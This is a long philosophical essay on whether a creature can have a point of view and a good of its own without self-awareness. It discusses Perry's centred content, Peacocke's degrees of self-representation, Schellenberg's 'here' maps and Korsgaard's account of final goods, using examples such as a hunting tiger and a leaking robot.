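# Whether a point of view can arise from coherent, self-interested thought without self-awareness

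## What is being asked: subjects, points of view and kinds of self-awareness

In the philosophy of mind, a subject is the one who has certain experiences, thoughts or aims, and a point of view is an organised way of perceiving and valuing the world from one centre. Adult humans have both a point of view and self-awareness, also called self-consciousness. They are aware of themselves as themselves, and show it by using the word "I". Philosophers have long disputed how far a point of view depends on self-awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) notes that Aristotle thought a person who perceives anything must also perceive their own existence. The dispute is hardest to settle for creatures that perceive, want and act in ways that serve themselves, but may never think of themselves.

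A tiger hunting a deer stays downwind, because the deer would bolt if it caught the tiger's scent. The tiger circles until the air blows from the deer towards it, then creeps closer. To hunt this way, it must detect where the deer is and which way the wind blows, both relative to its own position. It must also find the deer attractive, and that attraction must govern its movements until the chase is over. For the hunt to matter to someone, success or failure has to be good or bad for the tiger itself, not just for people who care about tigers.

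Should the list also require that the tiger be aware of itself? The moral philosopher Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, thinks that the hunt already involves self-awareness. A tiger downwind of its prey is locating itself with respect to the prey, which "suggests a form of self-consciousness". In an earlier lecture, *Facing the Animal You See in the Mirror* (2009), Korsgaard made the stronger claim that the same behaviour is a rudimentary form of self-consciousness. The later wording seems safer, because a tiger could manage much of the approach by keeping the smell of deer strong, and that rule does not refer to the tiger.

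### Centre, owner and felt perspective

"Subjective point of reference" can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A point of view can mean a centre, the place or party relative to which things are near or far, good or bad. On a car's navigation screen, roads are close to or far from the arrow, but nothing is good or bad for it. For the tiger, things seem to be near or far and also good or bad.

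"Subject" can also mean the owner of thoughts and aims. Ownership is harder to define, because people can have a thought without feeling in charge of it. Some people with schizophrenia report "thought insertion", in which they are aware of a thought in their mind but insist that somebody else is thinking it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* distinguishes a thought's author from its owner, and takes these patients to have lost the sense of authorship but kept the sense of ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may instead keep only a sense that the thought is in their own mind, and mean it literally when they deny that it is theirs.

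Daydreaming raises a milder version of the problem in healthy people. In *M-Autonomy*, Metzinger (2015) uses research on mind-wandering to argue that for about two thirds of their conscious lives, people cannot suspend or stop what they are thinking. He concludes that most conscious thought is "subpersonal", meaning that it happens in a person but is not something the person does. A mental event becomes part of a personal-level process only when it joins a conscious representation of oneself as a knower who directs attention and thought. On this account, an owner in the demanding sense of someone who controls their own thinking does need self-representation. But Metzinger also grants that daydreams typically come with a sense of ownership, so the two thirds of conscious life without this control should not be counted as time without an owner.

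Finally, the phrase can mean a felt perspective, in which there is something it is like to be at the centre. It seems that a thing could have a centre and aims without feeling anything, and the description of the tiger's hunt does not rule this out.

A centre might need no self-awareness, control over one's thoughts might need a good deal, and a felt perspective might need some only if feeling itself involves self-awareness. So even if the tiger has a centre, it may not own any thoughts, and the hunt may not feel like anything to it.

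### Kinds of self-awareness, from thick to thin

Every kind of self-awareness takes more than awareness of something that happens to be oneself. A woman who looks at an old photograph without realising that she is the child in it is aware of herself in one sense, but she is not self-aware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with Oedipus, who knew for years that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate but did not know that he himself would, because he did not know that he was the slayer. His knowledge about the slayer did not change his conduct until he learned that it was about himself, which led him to put out his eyes.

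The most demanding kind is reflective self-awareness, which is thinking about oneself or one's mental states using concepts such as "I". For example, a man about to send an angry letter notices his anger, thinks "I am only angry because I haven't eaten", and doesn't send it. Korsgaard describes this as locating oneself in mental space, among one's own thoughts and emotions. The tiger locates itself in physical space, and an animal that makes a gesture of submission when a dominant one arrives locates itself in social space. Korsgaard finds the evidence inconclusive on whether other animals can locate themselves in mental space.

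Bodily self-awareness requires less. With closed eyes a person can tell that their legs are crossed, and a pain in the foot seems to be in their own foot without any reasoning about whose foot it is. This awareness can be mistaken. In the rubber-hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen reported in 1998, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand in time with the subject's own hidden hand, and subjects report feeling the touch on the rubber one. Some philosophers doubt that bodily awareness is self-awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Martin objects that one can coherently wonder whether one is identical to one's body, as Descartes did, whereas an awareness of oneself as oneself should rule out that doubt. It is not obvious that the objection applies to creatures, such as tigers, that cannot raise the doubt.

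Perspectival self-consciousness is the philosopher Susan Hurley's term for consciously keeping track of how what one perceives depends on what one does. For example, a visitor walking round a statue takes the view to be changing because she is walking, not because the statue is turning. The psychologist James Gibson argued that perception always carries information about the perceiver as well as the surroundings. When an animal moves forward, for instance, the visual scene streams outward from the point it is heading towards. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts such information among the sources of self-consciousness. But information that an animal could use to learn about itself is different from awareness of itself. On one rival view of vision, a wall simply looks to be ahead, and the experience does not specify what it is ahead of.

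The thinnest kind is pre-reflective self-awareness, a supposed awareness of oneself that is part of every experience and requires no thought about oneself. A reader absorbed in a novel attends to the characters and not to the reading, but defenders of this view hold that the reader is still implicitly aware of being the one who reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to belief. Someone who believes that it is raining holds it true that it is raining, but the belief is about rain, not about truth. In the same way, an experience might involve its subject in how it presents things without being about that subject.

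The "thin" kinds of self-awareness are those that require little conceptual ability. They can still be common. If pre-reflective self-awareness exists, for example, every creature that experiences anything has it, including tigers.

### Two senses of "self-interested"

A thought is self-interested in its content if it is about the thinker's own interests, as when a man works out that moving abroad would ruin his pension. A thought can also be self-interested in its function, serving the thinker's interests without being about the thinker, as when a hungry man thinks only of the bread on the table and reaches for it.

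Self-interest in content presupposes a self-representation, meaning a mental state, or part of one, that stands for the creature itself. A case from the philosopher David Kaplan brings out why. Suppose that Smith's trousers are on fire. If Smith believes that his own trousers are on fire, plain self-interest will make him do something about it. If he believes only that Smith's are, and has forgotten or never knew that he is Smith, self-interest gives him no reason to move. So a thought about one's own interests has to do more than pick out the right person. It has to pick that person out as oneself. To ask whether a creature could have such thoughts with no self-representation is to ask for a contradiction. (It could perhaps have them without self-awareness, if the representation were not conscious. Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, allows for self-models that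 are causally active but not conscious.)

A being that functions in a self-interested way may or may not be self-aware. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes an extreme case: a being that acts systematically to satisfy its desires without representing to itself what it desires. The book calls this being a "blind wanton", following Harry Frankfurt's terminology, and says it is hard to see how a human agent could be in that condition. The tiger is a less extreme case, because it can represent the deer but may lack any representation of itself.

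A serious objection to drawing the line here is that action itself may require I-thoughts. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped only when he realized that he was that shopper. Many philosophers conclude that first-person thought is essential to explaining action. If they are right, anything that acts for its own benefit has such thoughts, and self-interest in function never occurs without self-interest in content.

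Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone waiting at an airport for Jones will signal to a man only if they believe he is Jones, yet nobody infers that thoughts about Jones have a deep tie to action. Perry's case also differs from the tiger's, because Perry went wrong by thinking of himself under a description ("the shopper with the torn sack") without recognising himself in it. A creature that cannot think of itself in this way cannot make that mistake, so it does not need an I-thought to correct it.

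### Locke's demand and the main answers

Much of the demand for self-awareness goes back to John Locke. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being with reason and reflection, which "can consider it self as it self, the same thinking thing" at different times and places. In a passage quoted by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he also wrote that the limbs of a man's body are part of himself because he feels for them and is concerned for them. If a hand is cut off, so that the man is no longer conscious of its heat and cold, it is for Locke no more a part of him than the remotest piece of matter. On this view, consciousness determines what belongs to the self, and a person's concern extends as far as their consciousness. It is then easy to conclude that where nobody is conscious of a self, there is nobody for things to matter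 to.

That does not follow, because Locke was defining a person, a being that can recognise itself from one time to another, and a creature might have a point of view without being a person. His example of the hand does not require reflection, only feeling heat and cold in a limb and caring about the limb. This looks like bodily self-awareness at most, which a tiger with a thorn in its paw plausibly has too. Elsewhere in the *Essay* he says that in every act of sensation, reasoning or thinking we are conscious of our own being, which is close to the pre-reflective view. Locke can therefore be cited for very different views of how much self-awareness a point of view requires, but only his definition of a person supports the strictest.

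The distinction between feeling and personhood is older than Locke. Browning and Veit (2025) find it in Thomas Aquinas, who took from Aristotle the distinction between a "sensitive soul", which feels pain and which humans share with animals, and a "rational soul", which is capable of abstract reflection. They suggest reading the sensitive soul as sentience and associate the rational soul with self-awareness or personhood.

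Philosophers have given five main answers to what makes something a subject. The strictest requires reflective self-awareness, and draws much of its support from Kant's claim that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of one's representations. A second requires only a thin kind of self-awareness, which many animals may have. A third holds that experience alone is enough, because an experience must belong to someone, whether or not they are aware of themselves. A fourth holds that organised agency is enough, so that a creature is a subject once its perceptions, wants and actions work together to serve its aims. Korsgaard gives this kind of unity a central place, though Korsgaard's *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace* reserves having a final good for beings with conscious selves. The fifth answer is that there is no subject to explain.

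David Hume and Metzinger are usually cited for that denial. Hume looked inward for a self and only ever found particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits this into a modest claim, that one never finds oneself without some mental state, and an immodest one, that there is nothing to find but mental states. Only the immodest claim rules out awareness of a self. Even then, Hume rejected only a separate self underneath the perceptions, and kept a self that is a bundle of them. Metzinger goes further and writes that "no such things as selves exist in the world". In his view there is only a self-model, which is the brain's ongoing representation of the organism's own body, emotions and thoughts. People cannot recognise most of this model as a model, so they take themselves to be, or to have, the self it depicts.

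Both denials leave the question about the tiger open. A bundle theorist must still explain why the smell of deer and the hunger belong to one bundle, and Metzinger still describes conscious experience as having a centre. Both deny only that there is an extra thing at that centre.

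## How a viewpoint can have a centre that it does not represent

To creep up on a deer, a tiger has to fit its steps to where the deer is relative to the tiger. It is tempting to conclude that the tiger must represent both the deer and itself. John Perry, the philosopher who followed the trail of sugar, rejected this kind of inference in a 1986 paper, *Thought without Representation*. His example was a cup of coffee. He sees the cup, reaches out, picks it up and drinks. How far he has to reach, and in which direction, depends on where the cup is relative to him, so he must have learned this by looking. But he is not in his own field of vision, and no part of his visual experience is a perception of him. Perry concluded that people can pick up this sort of information without using any idea of themselves. (His hand comes into view as he reaches, but he could see how far away the cup was before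 he moved.)

Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, makes the same point with a cat that sees a mouse and knows how far to pounce. Her view of the mouse carries information about how far it is from her, although she does not see herself. If she saw where the mouse was without relating it to anything, she would not know how far to jump. She also sees more than the mouse's place in the room, because a mouse that stays still takes up more of her visual field as she gets nearer.

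In *Self-Concepts*, Perry later used the example of a hen that sees a kernel of corn in a barnyard. Someone describing the hen would say she has learned that there is corn in front of her. The describer has to mention the hen, but if she spoke English, she could just think, "Lo, a piece of corn." She does need ideas of the other animals, because she runs from mean roosters and not from docile chickens, so she has to remember which is which. She doesn't have to keep track of which hen the corn is in front of, because the corn she sees in front is always in front of her.

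### Content with a gap for the subject

If nothing in Perry's experience stands for Perry, its content (what it represents to be the case) cannot be the complete fact that a cup is half a metre in front of Perry. It has to be something with a gap in it, like "a cup half a metre in front". That is not true or false by itself. It becomes true or false once there is a subject, s, and a time, t:

C(s, t) is true if there is a cup half a metre in front of s at t, and false otherwise.

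The experience supplies only the function C. Perry supplies s by having the experience, and the moment at which he looks supplies t. Philosophers call content of this kind "centred". Its truth depends on the subject, which makes the subject a parameter, but the content does not include the subject as a constituent. Two diners at opposite ends of a table could have experiences with the same content, and one could be right while the other was hallucinating a cup.

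De sá Pereira (2016), in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, defends this account for animals and infants that have no concept of themselves. In David Kaplan's standard theory of meaning, what a sentence expresses is true or false relative to a world and a time. De sá Pereira sees no reason not to add a place and a subject. On this view, a prey animal perceives something like "that predator is coming towards x", which is true or false relative to the animal that perceives it, so the content concerns that animal without referring to it.

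An example shows what a creature can do with such content. Suppose a forager stores two values for a patch of food: 3 metres away, and 40 degrees to the left of straight ahead. When it turns 10 degrees to the left, the distance stays the same and the angle drops to 30 degrees, which puts the food 2.6 metres ahead (3 × cos 30°) and 1.5 metres to the left (3 × sin 30°). After the forager walks 1 metre forward, the food is 1.6 metres ahead and still 1.5 metres to the left. The new distance is √(1.6² + 1.5²), or about 2.2 metres, and the new angle is about 43 degrees (tan 43° ≈ 1.5/1.6). The forager replaces the old values with these.

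In general, if the food is at distance r and angle a to the left, and the forager turns left by b and then walks a distance d, the food ends up at:

distance ahead = r cos(a − b) − d

distance to the left = r sin(a − b)

No symbol here stands for the forager. Although b and d measure what the forager has done, every turn and step in the sum is the forager's own, so the sum can leave out whose they are. A creature that consciously kept track of what it had done would, however, have something like Hurley's perspectival self-consciousness.

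Whether the stored values are correct still depends on the forager. If someone picks it up while it sleeps and puts it down two metres away, "2.2 metres, 43 degrees left" will probably become false, even though the food hasn't moved and the stored values haven't changed.

Wants can also leave out whoever has them. The want "food in the mouth" is satisfied when food gets into the mouth of whoever has the want. So a forager could perceive, want and act to its own advantage without representing itself. Such self-interest lies in a thought's function, not in its content.

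Perry was inconsistent about whether the centre of a viewpoint can go unrepresented. He imagined the Z-landers, who have never left Z-land and know of nowhere else. When they say "it is raining", they are right if it is raining in Z-land. As de sá Pereira points out, Perry says in one passage that such reports "concern" Z-land without being about it. In others he says that the whole report is about Z-land, although no word in it names the place. He calls Z-land an "unarticulated constituent" of the report, and treats the perceiver as an unarticulated constituent of perception. De sá Pereira objects that the Z-landers cannot tell Z-land from other countries or find it on a map, so supposing that they refer to it does not better explain anything they do. Similarly, before the voyages of discovery people told the time without referring to time zones, although their reports were correct only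 relative to one.

This disagreement matters less for the forager than it might seem, because on both readings no part of the stored state stands for the forager. The readings differ only over whether to include the forager in a description of what the whole state represents, and it is hard to see how anything the forager does could settle that.

### Three degrees of self-representation

A more substantial disagreement concerns how many creatures are like the forager. Peacocke distinguishes three degrees of self-representation in *The Mirror of the World*. Schellenberg (2016) sets out and disputes them in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*.

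A creature at Degree 0 is conscious and represents places and objects around it, but it represents nothing as "me" or "mine". Peacocke imagines an animal that drifts through liquid, absorbing food as it passes through nutritious regions. When it nears an object whose shape it recognises as dangerous, it releases a chemical. Its needs and desires explain what it does, but it does not represent them as its own. Schellenberg adds that such a creature could have memories, as long as they took the form "that place was warm" and not "I was in a warm place".

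A creature at Degree 1 has I-content, meaning content that represents the creature as itself, but without concepts. For example, it perceives a tree as in front of it, or the sun as to its right. At Degree 2 the creature also has the concept "I" and can use it in judgements. Peacocke thinks that each degree makes the next one possible. He also thinks that Degree 0 shows, against Kant, that consciousness can exist without self-consciousness.

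One reason to place the hen above Degree 0 is that whether "a predator is coming towards me" is correct depends on who perceives the predator. According to de Sá Pereira, Peacocke takes this dependence to be part of the nature of such content. But the truth of centred content also depends on the perceiver, so the argument works only if content has to be a complete proposition.

Mitchell, in *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account*, gives an example of this kind of dependence. He tries to lift a piece of furniture and drops it because it is too heavy, and then his brother lifts it with ease. Mitchell realises that heaviness is relative to the lifter. But the furniture may have felt simply heavy to him, rather than heavy-for-him, and that would explain equally well why he let go.

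Peacocke's other reason concerns combining information. An animal that perceives a pond to its left and is also aware of running straight ahead needs to register that the same animal is doing both. In Peacocke's solution, the animal stores both pieces of information in a file it keeps on itself. Centred content offers a simpler solution. If C₁(s, t) is the content that the pond is to the left and C₂(s, t) is the content that the subject is running straight ahead, the animal can combine them into "C₁ and C₂". Both apply to the same subject because the same animal is in both states, so it does not have to work out that the subjects match.

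But Peacocke has a good reply to anyone who argues directly from the coffee cup example. In a response printed after Schellenberg's article, he discusses Gareth Evans's remark that a person can know he is in front of a house just by perceiving the house, even though nothing he perceives corresponds to "I". Peacocke accepts the remark but takes it to be about which objects the person perceives, which leaves open how the perception presents them. A road sign that reads "London 40 miles" does not have its own name on it, but one could still argue that it means forty miles from this sign. So the fact that Perry cannot see himself does not show that his experience leaves him out.

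Someone whose shoulder hurts can be wrong about what is causing the pain, but not about whose pain it is. Defenders of non-conceptual I-content, such as José Luis Bermúdez, treat this immunity to error as one of the marks of self-conscious thought, and claim to find it in perception and bodily awareness. Musholt (2015), in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, argues that the immunity instead supports the view that such experience does not represent the subject at all, since a judgement based on it could not then pick out the wrong subject. This explanation seems neat but does not exclude others. When a critic pressed the point, Musholt was not certain of having a convincing argument that the rival view could not explain the immunity as well.

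De sá Pereira thinks that Degree 1 is unstable in any case. He argues that if an animal's flight is good evidence that it represents a predator as coming towards itself, the flight is equally good evidence that it represents "I am in danger" and "I must run". But an animal that can combine a representation of itself with any property it can think of has a concept of itself, according to a test that Evans proposed. So the animal either has a primitive self-concept or does not represent itself at all, and which of these is true is an empirical question.

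Fleeing from a predator does not seem enough to show that an animal has a concept of itself. Evans's test requires the animal to be able to combine its representation of itself with every property it can think of, and fleeing shows two or three combinations at most. An animal might be able to represent a predator as approaching it without being able to represent itself as smaller than its sister. So there might still be creatures at Degree 1, but fleeing does not show that an animal is one of them.

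### Is "here" enough for bodily action?

The forager's pair of values has no mark for the centre at all. A creature could also mark the centre as a place without marking it as itself. Schellenberg uses five maps to show the difference:

1. a map with no mark for any position
2. a map with an unlabelled dot
3. a map with a dot labelled with a name, such as "Sam"
4. a map with a dot labelled "here"
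5. a map with a dot labelled "me"

Only the "me" map has I-content. I-content lets a creature represent another animal as angry with the creature itself, rather than as angry with Sam, angry with whatever is at this place, or simply angry. The "here" map has here-content, which marks a place without marking anyone.

Mitchell thinks that some experiences need a "here". A perceiver can see an object as "to the left" without the "of me". But a ball flying towards someone's face seems to be coming towards something, so the experience can't simply leave out the end point. Mitchell suggests that this end point is a non-conceptual "here" and not a "me". The forager could get by with less, since while standing still it could register an approaching object as a shrinking distance. But Mitchell is asking what the experience is like, and registering a shrinking distance may not capture how an approaching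 ball looks.

Peacocke and Schellenberg disagree about what a creature without I-content could do. Peacocke's drifting animal acts only in ways such as releasing chemicals or changing its colour or electric charge. He allows that it may release a chemical because it is close to something dangerous, so where things are can affect what it does. But he writes that it "does not engage in actions that are bodily movements". On his view, an animal that reaches or pounces already represents itself, whereas Schellenberg thinks here-content is enough for intentional bodily action.

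Schellenberg's argument starts from the fact that people can see a coin as round even when they look at it from an angle. To do this, they must distinguish the coin's actual shape from how it looks from here, so they must represent "here" as one viewpoint among others. Schellenberg argues that the simplest way to represent it is as the place from which one is perceiving and would act. This takes a point of origin and some axes, such as up and down or left and right. The axes come from how one is disposed to move. When a woman tilts her head, things do not look as if they are about to slide off the earth, because "up" for her depends on how she would move her body, not on which way her head points. The origin and axes move with her as she walks about, and she never has to label the origin "me".

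Part of this argument is a problem for Peacocke even if one rejects the rest. He accepts that a Degree 0 creature perceives constant shapes and sizes. If perceiving them involves being ready to move in relation to them, as Schellenberg argues, then a creature incapable of bodily action could not perceive them.

It is less clear that here-content is *enough* for intentional action. Schellenberg points out that people's perceptions of this kind help to explain their actions. But this shows only that here-content contributes, since I-content might still come in through what the person wants or intends. The forager example partly answers this objection, because the forager reaches the food using a distance, an angle and a want that does not represent the forager. That seems enough for steering. Whether the steering is also intentional depends on whether the forager really has wants and aims,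 which adding a "me" to its map would not give it.

Schellenberg argues that having a perspective involves perceptual capacities, which are low-level abilities to discriminate things and single them out, as well as a location and here-content. Location alone is not enough, since everything has one. Adding here-content is not enough either, because two perceivers could take turns at the same spot and perceive the same scene differently. For example, someone who can tell red from green will pick out the ripe berries on a bush, while someone who is colour-blind may not, from the same place. On this account, a perspective has an external element, which is the perceiver's location and the things singled out, and an internal element, which is the capacities used. Neither element includes any representation of the perceiver.

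This explains how perspectives from one place can differ. It does not explain why anything has a perspective at all, because a machine that sorts fruit by colour also distinguishes between red and green from a particular location. Schellenberg can set that problem aside, since she is describing creatures that already have experiences. But to decide whether a creature is a subject, we need to know whether anything matters to it, as well as whether it can discriminate and steer.

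### When a creature needs a symbol for itself

To tell whether a creature lacks self-representation, we need to know what would count as having it. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, work this out with a robot version of Perry's trail of sugar. A robot called JP-B4 is leaking oil and needs to take itself, not some other robot, to the repair shop. The belief "I am leaking oil" may not be enough to get it there. If its repair routine is to find whatever is leaking, grab it and tow it to the shop, JP-B4 would look for something called "I" and report that it could not find it.

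Now change the routine so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive to the shop, while any other name makes it go and fetch the robot with that name. The belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" will then get it repaired. Anderson and Perlis conclude that the word "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing oneself. What matters is how a token, or internal symbol, connects to action. They count "JP-B4" as a self-representation for JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

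- JP-B4 uses the token to represent.
- The token represents JP-B4.
- Whenever JP-B4 means to do something to whatever the token stands for, it in fact does it to JP-B4.

Perry's description of himself as the only bearded philosopher in the market meets the first two conditions but not the last. If he sets out to stop the only bearded philosopher in the market and does not realise that he is that philosopher, he goes down the aisle to look for him.

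By this definition the forager does not represent itself, because none of its symbols stands for it. The "here" map is a harder case. Normally "here" stands for a place, so a creature that decides to guard "here" guards a patch of ground. But suppose the mark moved with the creature, and whenever the creature set out to clean or feed whatever was at the mark, it cleaned or fed itself. The mark would then seem to meet all three conditions and so count as a self-representation, whatever its label. Whether the mark means "here" or "me" therefore depends on how the creature uses it. In Schellenberg's examples of perceiving and reaching, it means "here", because it fixes where other things are and is never the target of an action.

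Anderson and Perlis think that JP-B4 does need a token for itself, because it has to separate what it learns about itself from what it learns about other robots. If it recorded every oil leak it saw under "JP-B4", it would drive to the repair shop whenever another robot leaked. The problem gets worse when robots share beliefs. In a rescue team, one robot might believe that a train is rushing towards it, while another believes that it must keep still because a tiger is prowling nearby. If they pool these beliefs without recording whose is whose, the first robot may keep still and be crushed by the train, or the second may run and be mauled by the tiger.

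This shows that a creature that deals with others needs to distinguish them from itself, but not that it needs a token for itself. Perry's hen has ideas of the roosters, and any information she doesn't file under one of them can guide her own movements without a label. Anderson and Perlis note that there are many ways to register the difference between self and others. They also point out that the sensors in a robot's joints report on only one body, so the robot doesn't have to work out whose arm has moved. They have JP-B4 label these reports "JP-B4" anyway, so that it can combine them with what it sees. But a simpler robot that used the reports only to move its arm could leave the label off.

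A creature can no longer leave itself out of its representations when it learns about itself in the way it normally learns about others. Van Leeuwen retells the story of the physicist Ernst Mach, who got on a bus, failed to recognise his own reflection in a mirror at the far end, and thought, "That man is a shabby pedagogue." To do anything about his clothes, Mach had to connect what he had learned about the man with what he knew about himself from feeling and looking around, and for that he needed an idea of himself. Perry thinks this is when a creature first needs such an idea, and that animals which recognise themselves in mirrors have reached this point.

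Conversation can create the same need. In an example from de sá Pereira, someone's companion, who isn't wearing his glasses, asks her whether a predator is coming. To answer him, she has to treat her own view as one of two, which she never had to do when she was only running away. Likewise, the Z-landers need a name for Z-land once visiting anthropologists give them phones and they start discussing the weather with people elsewhere.

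A human adult has an idea of this kind and may use it even in simple acts. Perry defines the idea by what it does. It collects what people learn in ways that normally inform them about themselves, such as feeling an itch, and it motivates acts that normally affect the person who does them, such as scratching. Van Leeuwen takes this to mean that the idea figures in a person's desire whenever they lift a cup to their own lips. If so, Perry represents himself when he wants the coffee, though not when he sees the cup. People can also hold a cup to someone else's lips, so it helps if their desires specify who is to drink. A hen that pecks at corn can only feed herself, so her desire for it does not have to specify who is to eat.

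## How needs make things good or bad for someone

The forager's stored distance and angle will get it to the food, but they do not explain why starving would be bad for it. A delivery robot could steer just as well by the same two stored numbers, yet if its battery ran out, that would presumably be bad only for its owner. To have a stake in what happens, a creature needs a good of its own, meaning that some things are good or bad for the creature itself and not just for those who use it.

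Korsgaard's account of where such a good comes from starts with the claim that all value is "tethered", meaning that nothing is good unless it is good for someone. *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), a draft of part of a new book, defends this claim against G. E. Moore. Moore suggested that something is good for a person if it is good in itself and the person has it. But if a carrot were good for a rabbit in that way, it would be just as good for a cat that had one. Carrots are good for rabbits because of what rabbits need. So goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature with a certain nature, and the account has to explain what kinds of entities things can be good for.

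### Knives, plants and animals

Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "good". A thing is functionally good when it has the properties that let it do its job well, as a sharp knife does. Whatever gives it those properties or preserves them is functionally good *for* it. A final good is an end of action, something worth having or bringing about for its own sake. Korsgaard tries to show in three stages how final goods grew out of functional ones.

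A whetstone is good for a knife only because people need knives for cutting. The 2025 draft extends this point with the example of a hammer. A good hammer is heavy enough to drive a nail and light enough for a person to swing accurately. It would be useless to a creature without arms and hands, so what seems good for the hammer is really good for the carpenter who uses it.

Unlike a knife, which does not sharpen itself, a plant looks after itself, for example by growing deeper roots in dry soil. Korsgaard follows Aristotle, who noticed that organisms are made of fragile materials that constantly wear out, and that they replace these by feeding. They also reproduce. On this view, an organism's function is to stay alive and reproduce, and rain and sunshine are functionally good for a plant because they help it do so. As far as anyone knows, though, the plant does not experience the rain as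 welcome.

Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, argues that awareness of its surroundings alone would not help an organism, because it would not move the organism to act. A deer that saw a tiger and felt no urge to run would soon be dead. So perception had to come with valence, the attractive or aversive character that things have for a creature. Korsgaard dates the beginnings of this to about 600 million years ago, and thinks that hunger, pain, fear and enjoyment came with it. Once an animal is drawn to food and goes after it, food becomes an end for the animal as well as something that keeps it working. Korsgaard concludes that final goods came into the world with animals.

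An animal can still be attracted to things that are not good for it. People crave salt and fat because their ancestors needed to stock up before lean times. When the lean times never come, satisfying the craving harms them. Korsgaard holds that pleasure is a perception of what is good and, like other perceptions, can be mistaken. Something can be a final good for an animal only if it helps the animal function well, and only if the animal experiences its own condition as good or bad and pursues what it needs.

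Korsgaard treats the pursuit of a goal as a continuum. She imagines a fish that keeps biting at tinsel on the water. It hardly matters whether we describe this fish as trying to eat or as snapping at something bright. A smarter fish gives up as soon as it finds that the tinsel is inedible, which shows that it was trying to eat. A tiger that circles until the wind is right is much further along the continuum.

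The third stage has a gap, however. Korsgaard says that an animal experiences its own condition, and the things that affect it, as good or bad *for itself*. But a hungry animal is attracted to food, and the want "food in the mouth" can guide a forager without representing the forager. An animal might therefore be drawn to what it needs without experiencing anything as good for itself. Hunger and pain are harder cases for this objection because they seem to be experiences of the animal's own condition, but an animal might still feel hunger without taking the hunger to be its own.

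### Whose good is it?

Korsgaard raises an objection to the idea that organisms have functions. Nobody designed organisms to stay alive. They were produced by natural selection, which favours whatever leaves descendants. One could reply that evolution explains how self-maintaining things can exist without a designer. But most animals are not very good at maintaining themselves. Hydras and a certain jellyfish may die only through accidents, whereas most animals grow old and die even without one. This might help the species by providing a fresh supply of slightly different individuals. So instead of saying that an animal's function is to keep itself going, one could equally say that its function is to keep the species going and then die, in which case ageing would be part of functioning well.

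Korsgaard accepts that functions depend on a point of view. When we say that a knife is for cutting, we speak as people who sometimes have to cut things. But this seems to make the problem worse, because what is functionally good for an organism would then also depend on who is looking. A farmer might see a cow as a way to produce milk, and a biologist might see it as a way for genes to spread. We can't learn what is good for the cow from either view. If functional goods change so easily with the observer, final goods cannot be based on them.

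Korsgaard replies that a conscious animal has its own point of view, which settles whose good is in question. When animals began to pursue their needs through action, consciousness also evolved and became part of what each animal is. The "me" in "good for me" refers to a conscious subject and agent, along with the body that supports it. Ageing may be good for a man's species or his genes, but it is not good for *him* in this sense. Korsgaard (2022) writes in *Precis of fellow creatures* that the function exists from the point of view of the organisms themselves, and that this point of view came into existence as the conscious self evolved.

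This looks circular, as Korsgaard admits. Final goods were supposed to be functional goods that an animal pursues, but now something seems to be a functional good only if it serves the subject who has the final good. Korsgaard answers that the thing whose good we are explaining has changed, because it has acquired a self, and that the order of explanation has not been reversed.

Reasoning about what is good without using the concept "I" can resolve the circularity if we can identify a point of view without first knowing what is good for it.

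 Such reasoning never has to ask what the animal would call "me". It could go like this:

1. Find out what the animal perceives, what it is drawn to and what it does, and how far these fit together. This picks out a subject.
2. Work out what keeps that subject going. This is its functional good.
3. Correct the animal's wants in the light of step 2.

No step relies on a later one. The craving for salt belongs to step 1 and heart disease to step 2, because a heart attack would put an end to the subject who has the craving. Korsgaard describes the self as "functionally unified" and links its unity to how effectively it can pursue its ends. This need not make the account circular again, because "ends" here can just mean whatever the animal goes after, whether or not it is good for the animal.

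A drawback of breaking the circle this way is that it excludes plants. If an organism's function exists from its own point of view, then a plant has no function of its own, and rain is good for it only as a whetstone is good for a knife. An organism that maintains itself has nothing at stake until it has a point of view. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2025 draft that the good "came into existence with life". According to the same draft, though, what is good for someone appears as a form of goodness only to creatures that see some things as worth aiming at.

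Reproduction is also a problem. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. If the salmon's functional good is whatever keeps the conscious subject going, spawning is bad for it. If its functional good also includes reproduction, it is less clear why ageing should be left out, since ageing may serve the species too. Korsgaard can point out that animals seek to mate and do not seek to grow old. But then an animal's good depends partly on what it wants, and its wants are not just a response to what is already good for it.

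If the hunt matters to the tiger, a further question is whether it should matter to anyone else. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard argues that people who act for reasons take their ends to be good from everyone's point of view, and so as part of a good that all can share. They should then see the ends of other people and animals in the same way. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects that "good from everyone's point of view" is ambiguous. If a thief takes someone's poorly guarded possessions, the victim can see why this makes sense for a person in the thief's situation but still have no reason to help. Similarly, a deer capable of such thoughts might recognise that the hunt is good for the tiger and still have no reason to want it to succeed. This objection concerns what others owe the tiger, so it doesn't count against the claim that the tiger has a stake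 in the hunt.

### How much self-awareness Korsgaard requires

In replying to the objection about functions, Korsgaard wrote of the thing that one experiences and identifies as "me". That sounds like self-awareness, and Korsgaard asks whether a self requires it. Some people think that a self, unlike most things, exists only if its owner is aware of it. Korsgaard finds this plausible, though it may seem paradoxical that anyone could be aware of something that would not exist without that awareness. A point of view separates oneself from the rest of the world, and it does so from the inside, so whoever has one is aware of being distinct from everything else. Korsgaard counts this as a kind of self-awareness and adds that the account of final goods seems to require it.

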